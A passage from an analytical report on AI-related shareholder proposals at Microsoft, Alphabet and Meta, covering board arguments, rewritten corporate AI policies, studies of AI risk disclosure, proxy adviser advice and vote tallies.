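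| What the proposal requested | What the board cited | What remained missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks to operations and finances | No assessment | The whole item |
| Risks to public welfare | Research on foreign influence operations; product papers on identifying and measuring risks | An overall assessment of harm from Microsoft's own role |
| Steps to remedy the harm | Product safeguards, labels for AI images, industry standards and partnerships | Little |
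| Effectiveness of those steps | An outside test of Designer; figures in EU filings | Comparable test results for chatbots and search |
| Annual updates | A public commitment to report every year | Nothing |

The filers had pressed hardest for results on effectiveness. Microsoft reported that an outside assessor had found Designer's safeguards 88% effective at preventing problematic content, rising to 96% after the company added more, a two-thirds drop in failures. The filers could no longer say that Microsoft offered only general policies.

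But the test covered only Designer, which makes images, while much of the filers' evidence concerned chatbots that gave wrong answers in text, including about elections. The result also depends on what the assessor asked Designer to draw. A filter that stops 96% of simple requests may stop far fewer from someone who rewords a request until it works. The board did not say how many requests were tested or what counted as "problematic".

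The EU filings may fill part of the gap. The board said Microsoft reported every six months, with detailed figures on a range of measures against disinformation. These figures can help investors follow the company's activity, but counts of actions taken don't measure how much false content got through.

The board's duplication argument was mostly right about the steps Microsoft was taking, partly right about their effectiveness, and wrong about financial risk.

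The second edition, published in June 2025, added descriptions of tools for measuring risks in images, audio and video, and in AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. It also described how Microsoft was preparing for the EU's AI Act. These additions mainly covered new technologies and laws rather than the filers' narrower question about misinformation.

### Policies that changed after the votes

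Alphabet's board used the AI Principles as evidence in its 2024 proxy statement, citing the pledges not to pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm or technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Less than a year later, in February 2025, Google rewrote the principles and removed the entire list of applications it would not pursue, which had also ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

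Google's new principles still include human oversight, testing, and alignment with international law and human rights as aims for how the company develops AI, but they no longer list things it will refuse to build. Google's leaders explained the change partly by citing global competition in AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. The deleted pledges were directly relevant to the 2025 proposal about Alphabet's military and surveillance customers.

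The episode weakens the board's case because it shows that managers can withdraw a safeguard the board has cited as a reason to vote no. But Trillium's amendment might not have saved the list. Trillium wanted the audit committee to make sure that managers implemented the principles, and a committee with that duty could have gone on to enforce the shorter version.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. The board had cited the fact-checking network the previous spring in arguing against the misinformation proposal. The network continued in other countries, and user notes may work well for some kinds of false content. Even so, American shareholders who had voted no because of the fact-checkers lost part of their reason for doing so.

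According to SHARE (2026), Alphabet's board removed civil and human rights from the audit committee's responsibilities in October 2025. Trillium had wanted to strengthen that committee. SHARE argued that the change left no committee clearly responsible for human rights risks, including those from AI, and that Alphabet had not adequately explained the decision.

Removing civil and human rights from the committee's responsibilities undercuts one of the board's arguments. In 2024, Alphabet had said that the charter didn't need to name AI because the committee's existing areas of risk already covered it, and it had listed civil and human rights among the areas AI could affect. After the removal, it was less clear whether the committee covered AI's effects on people's rights. The full board could still oversee those effects, and its earlier point that a charter doesn't measure how much attention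 a subject gets would apply to removing a subject as well as adding one.

SHARE responded by filing a new proposal jointly with Parnassus Investments, an American fund manager, and the Danish pension company PFA. They asked Alphabet to make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing how the company develops and deploys AI, including risks to users' human rights. Unlike Trillium's request, the new one did not depend on the AI Principles, which Google had since rewritten.

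The filers noted that Microsoft and Meta, unlike Alphabet, had assigned AI oversight to board committees. They also cited a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations, and settlements of lawsuits alleging that chatbots had harmed minors. The settlements show that AI products can cost Alphabet money, but not that a clearer charter would have prevented the harm. The proposal was due for a vote at the June 2026 meeting, where it could not pass if Page and Brin both voted against it.

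### Two studies of what companies disclose

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual filings, known as 10-Ks, from over 7,000 companies for mentions of AI risk. US law requires public companies to describe their most significant business risks in these filings. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

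The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies and sorted them by type. Their sample included the ten largest American technology companies, among them Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Those ten wrote an average of 17 sentences each about legal risks from AI and 11 about competition, but only 8 about risks to society, such as misinformation and cyberattacks.

The large technology companies also tended to blame such risks on misuse by others and rarely acknowledged their own part. Meta, for example, warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" using AI technologies. This kind of disclosure doesn't answer the filers' question, which was about the company's own role in spreading misinformation. It does partly cover the legal and financial risks that Microsoft's board had left out of its reply, though the researchers found much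 of the language generic.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 10-Ks. The researchers collected 539 documents, mostly in early 2026, for the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. An AI model identified passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and human reviewers checked the results. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks.

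The 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI models, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, did better, acknowledging an average of 8 risks each. Eleven of them mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users.

The researchers reported most results by group, so their averages can't show which of the three companies disclosed most. But a finding that no company disclosed a risk applies to all three. In their data, none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that competition between AI developers could lead them to release unsafe systems. That includes Microsoft and Alphabet, which Arjuna had accused of rushing their products to market. Only two of the 100 acknowledged misalignment, so at least one of the three companies did not.

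Saeri and colleagues may have missed some documents, and a company can manage a risk without writing about it. They found that 71 of the 100 largest companies described at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but rarely in enough detail to connect it to a particular risk. The filers had made much the same complaint about the three companies, and these results suggest that it applied widely.

### Where the disclosures came from

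There is no clear evidence that a shareholder proposal caused any of the disclosures the boards cited, and most had another source. Microsoft promised its annual transparency report to the US government five months before the first vote on AI misinformation. Alphabet did its risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act, and both companies filed disinformation reports under the EU code. Microsoft also told shareholders that, from 2025, the EU's AI Act would require it to publish a summary of its training data. That summary would meet part of the National Legal and Policy Center's request.

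The growth in 10-K disclosures also suggests causes beyond shareholder proposals. Thousands of companies began to mention AI risks after 2022, and most of them never faced a proposal on the subject. Neither research team compared companies that had received proposals with similar companies that hadn't, so their results can't rule out some influence from the shareholders who filed proposals.

The most plausible case of shareholder influence is the section on misinformation in Microsoft's first transparency report. In its October 2023 reply to Arjuna's proposal, the board said the report would cover misinformation. A year later, it said the section had addressed many of the issues the proposal raised, and that Microsoft was considering investors' views as it planned further improvements. The proposal may therefore have affected the contents of a report that Microsoft had already agreed to publish.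 But the board presented this coverage as part of the promise to the government, so Microsoft might have included it without shareholder pressure.

Proposals that reach a vote are also poor evidence of filers' influence, because filers often withdraw a proposal when the company agrees to disclose more, as the AFL-CIO did at Disney and Comcast. The proposals that went to a vote at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were the ones on which the two sides had failed to agree.

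## What the proxy advisers recommended and how shareholders voted

Two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the US market. Their clients can ignore the advice, and at Microsoft many did.

### What Glass Lewis counted as a risk

Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2024) for Microsoft's December 2024 meeting recommended voting for the proposals on misinformation and data sourcing, and against those on AI for oil and gas and on data centres in countries with poor human rights records.

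Glass Lewis presumes that directors know more about the company than shareholders do and will act in shareholders' interests, unless it suspects illegal or unethical conduct. To overcome that presumption, a filer must show that the requested action would clearly protect or increase the value of the shares. The risk therefore has to be financially material, meaning large enough to matter to someone who owns the stock for its returns. Harm to the public counts only if it could eventually cost Microsoft money.

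Glass Lewis said As You Sow, which filed the oil and gas proposal, had not identified any tangible financial harm. As You Sow had argued that Microsoft's oil and gas work was driving employees away, but it named only two who had left over it. Glass Lewis accepted that Microsoft could face significant legal and reputational risks over its data centres, but it found the company's disclosures adequate and saw no evidence of "an imminent threat to shareholder value".

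The misinformation proposal did better because Microsoft had reportedly invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own products. Glass Lewis reviewed a defamation suit against OpenAI and a New York ruling that let claims over a mass shooting proceed against social media companies. It wanted Microsoft to discuss how well its policies worked, which was also the filers' main concern. It said more disclosure on data sourcing would help shareholders understand how Microsoft managed AI risks.

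Glass Lewis applied the test unevenly. It faulted As You Sow for not showing a tangible loss, but backed the misinformation proposal because the risks were "potentially material". This seems to be partly because it considered Microsoft's existing disclosures sufficient on energy customers and data centres, but not on whether the misinformation safeguards worked.

The British fund manager Aviva explained its 2024 vote for Alphabet's misinformation proposal in a sentence that closely matches one in Glass Lewis's Microsoft analysis. This suggests Glass Lewis made the same case at Alphabet.

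ISS's advice is harder to infer from investors' explanations. Allianz Global Investors, Candriam and Principal gave identical reasons for supporting several of the Microsoft proposals, which suggests a shared source. These included the oil and gas proposal, which Glass Lewis recommended voting against, so the source was probably another adviser. But advisers also sell specialised voting policies to clients who want to give more weight to social issues, so the shared wording isn't enough to establish ISS's standard recommendation. In 2025, ISS and Glass Lewis gave opposite advice on Microsoft's human rights due diligence proposal.

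### The results

The table covers Microsoft's three meetings and the 2024 meetings of Meta and Alphabet. The last column shows estimated support without the votes of founders, executives, directors and strategic investors. The estimates come from *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025), a study for the research firm Morningstar that covers 15 AI proposals. Microsoft's insiders hold too few shares to affect its results.

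| Meeting | Request | Support | Support without insiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, Dec 2023 | Misinformation | 21.2% | — |
| Meta, May 2024 | Misinformation | 16.73% | 54% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Targeted advertising | 14% | 46% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Targeted advertising | 19% | 48% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Misinformation | 17.61% | 46% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Board committee oversight of AI | 7.40% | 19% |
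| Microsoft, Dec 2024 | Data sourcing | 36.19% | — |
| Microsoft, Dec 2024 | Data centres and human rights | 32.03% | — |
| Microsoft, Dec 2024 | Misinformation | 18.67% | — |
| Microsoft, Dec 2024 | AI for oil and gas | 9.71% | — |
| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | Data centres and human rights | 27.48% | — |
| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | Human rights due diligence | 26.34% | — |
| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | Data usage | 13.36% | — |
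| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | AI for oil and gas | 8.75% | — |
| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | Audit of European security programme | 0.79% | — |
| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | Censorship in generative AI | 0.69% | — |

Microsoft excludes abstentions when it calculates these percentages. In the 2024 misinformation vote, according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), shareholders cast 956,598,432 votes for the proposal and 4,167,583,544 against, which amounts to 18.67% support. Holders of another 74.9 million shares abstained, and including them would reduce support to 18.4%.

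At the 2024 meeting, investors gave more support to the data centre proposal, which Glass Lewis opposed (32% of the vote), than to the misinformation proposal, which it supported (less than 19%).

Some of the proposals fell below the SEC's thresholds for resubmission. The data proposal needed 15% on its second vote and received 13.36%, so Microsoft could exclude a similar proposal from its ballot for about three years. The same applies to the oil and gas proposal. The two proposals that received less than 1% missed the 5% threshold for a first vote.

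### Meta without Zuckerberg's votes

Open MIC has published two figures, 53.6% and 56.3%, for independent shareholders' support for the misinformation proposal at Meta. If either is correct, a majority of independent votes went against the board.

Estimating support among Meta's outside shareholders requires total support, Zuckerberg's share of the votes, and turnout among everyone else. Suppose Meta's shares carry 100 votes, 61 held by Zuckerberg and 39 by other shareholders. Holders of about 69% of Microsoft's shares voted for or against the misinformation proposal in 2024. If Meta's outside shareholders voted at the same rate, they cast about 27 votes, for a total of 88 with Zuckerberg's. Support of 16.73% at Meta is then about 14.7 votes. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal, all 14.7 came from outside shareholders, or about 55% of the votes they cast.

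Estimated support among outside shareholders depends heavily on their turnout. It is 53.6% if 71% of the outside votes were cast, 56.3% if 66% were cast, and 43% if all were cast. Stewart and Meng put it at 54% to the nearest whole number, which fits Open MIC's lower figure but not its higher one. The claim of a narrow majority is therefore reasonable if insiders voted against the proposal.

### Blocked by founders, or rejected by investors?

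The misinformation proposal at Meta had strong support and can fairly be described as blocked by founder votes. At Alphabet, the two most popular AI proposals won 46% and 48% of the independent vote, so they would have narrowly failed even without the founders' votes. Trillium's request for committee oversight would have lost heavily.

Microsoft's shareholders rejected every proposal. The company has no controlling founder, so large fund managers had far more influence there than at Alphabet or Meta. In November 2024, Vanguard held 9.06% of Microsoft's shares, BlackRock 7.45% and State Street 3.89%. If Vanguard and BlackRock had voted all their shares for the data-sourcing proposal, it would have passed with about 61%. The misinformation proposal would have reached only about 48%, even with all three managers' support. These estimates are upper limits, because some of the managers' clients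 choose how to vote their own shares.

Vanguard voted against all 15 proposals that Stewart and Meng studied. State Street supported none but abstained on the data sourcing proposal at Microsoft. That proposal drew 217 million abstentions, about three times as many as the misinformation proposal, and State Street probably accounts for much of the difference. BlackRock supported only the targeted advertising proposal at Alphabet, saying its vote might speed up the company's progress on "material social issues".

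Norway's sovereign wealth fund, managed by Norges Bank Investment Management, supported nine of the 15 proposals. It voted for the misinformation proposals at all three companies but against the proposals on data sourcing at Microsoft and committee oversight at Alphabet. Stewart and Meng's voting table shows the fund supporting the proposal on targeted advertising at Alphabet, but their list of investors' explanations puts it among the opponents. The list is probably wrong, because several of the explanations in it discuss board oversight instead of advertising.

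The 20 American managers in the study supported 30% of the AI proposals on average, compared with 77% for the 15 European ones. These averages give a small manager the same weight as Vanguard, so they are a poor guide to how many shares each group voted.

An investor could vote against a proposal and still think the risk was important. All 15 European managers supported the misinformation proposals at Alphabet and Meta, but six of them opposed the one at Microsoft in 2024. Aberdeen, a British manager, cited Microsoft's transparency report and the outside test of Designer. Legal & General called Microsoft a leader in disclosure on the subject. The duplication argument made by Microsoft's board had therefore persuaded some investors who had voted against other technology companies.

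Stewart and Meng found no manager that opposed a proposal because the issue was immaterial. Schroders, another British manager, came close in an explanation they reproduce, telling Chipotle's shareholders in effect that automation posed no material near-term risk to the restaurant chain's workforce. More often, opponents said existing disclosure was good enough or the request was too prescriptive.

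### Was support shrinking?

The Morningstar study gives some support to the filers' view. Excluding insiders' votes, the 15 AI proposals won an average of 30%, almost double the 16% for 400 environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2024. However, much of this gap comes from five proposals at Meta and Alphabet, which averaged 43%. The other ten averaged 23%, which is still higher than 16%.

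The gap is also smaller among proposals with at least 30% support from independent shareholders. In that group, the AI proposals averaged 44% and the environmental and social ones 39%. The study ends in March 2025, so it doesn't include Microsoft's meeting that December.

Support at Microsoft fell for every request that came to a second vote in these results. Support for the misinformation proposal fell by about 2.5 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. Between 2024 and 2025, support fell by 4.6 points for the data centre proposal and by one point for the oil and gas proposal. ISS supported 43% of environmental and social proposals in 2024 but only 10% in early 2025. That change could have reduced support for AI proposals too, although the declines at Microsoft were modest except for the one on the National Legal and Policy Center's request about data.

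### Why support for the data proposal collapsed

Support for the group's request fell from 36.19% to 13.36% in a year, although the two versions were nearly identical.

Microsoft recorded 1.12 billion fewer votes in favour in 2025 than in 2024, 1.26 billion more against and about 150 million fewer abstentions, so lower turnout doesn't explain the fall in support. The lost support equalled about 15% of all Microsoft's shares. Vanguard and BlackRock could not have withdrawn support, because they had already opposed the proposal in 2024. The four largest managers after the big three held less than 10% of the company between them, so the change must have involved many investors.

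A change in ISS's advice is a plausible explanation for the fall in support, because it can change many clients' votes at once. If ISS supported the first proposal and opposed the second, that would explain both the size and the speed of the fall. ISS has become less supportive of environmental and social proposals in general, but that does not prove that it changed its advice on this one.

Better disclosure at Microsoft is another possible explanation. The company had published a second transparency report and the EU's training-data summary was on the way, so some investors may have decided they no longer needed the requested report.

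A vote at Apple makes that explanation less convincing. In February 2025, 11 weeks after the 36% result at Microsoft, a similar request at Apple received 12%. Nothing that Microsoft published later in 2025 could have affected that vote. Invesco, Principal and Fidelity International all supported the request at Microsoft but opposed it at Apple. Aviva opposed the request at Microsoft but supported it at Apple, citing Apple's partnership with OpenAI and a lawsuit over eavesdropping by Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

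The wording may have hurt the Apple proposal. At Microsoft in 2024, the filer asked about risks from "real or potential" misuse of data. The Apple version left out those words and referred to Apple's "unethical or improper usage", so investors may have been reluctant to endorse what looked like an accusation. Even so, the two companies' 2025 results were so similar that Microsoft's 36% in 2024 looks like the exception.

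The filer's politics are a weaker explanation. Just before the 2024 meeting, the National Legal and Policy Center had campaigned against the re-election of Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, partly over his political activism. Its data proposal still won more than a third of the vote, with support from European managers such as Amundi and Nordea. The two conservative proposals about censorship may have made investors more suspicious of the 2025 request, but there is no direct evidence of this.

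### The vote due on 8 December 2026

According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, the 56 filers of the renewed human rights due diligence proposal hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, up from $80 million for the previous year's filers. The increase will barely affect the vote, because $300 million is about 0.01% of Microsoft's $3.3 trillion value in late 2024.

Microsoft's disclosure in June 2026 could matter more. The company published a summary of its second review of how the Israeli military used its technology. The filers say the review found that the military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. They object that the summary does not explain the review's methods or say whether the military used the data to choose targets in Gaza. Investors who accept those criticisms have a new reason to vote for the proposal, but those who wanted only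 some account of the review may be satisfied with the summary.
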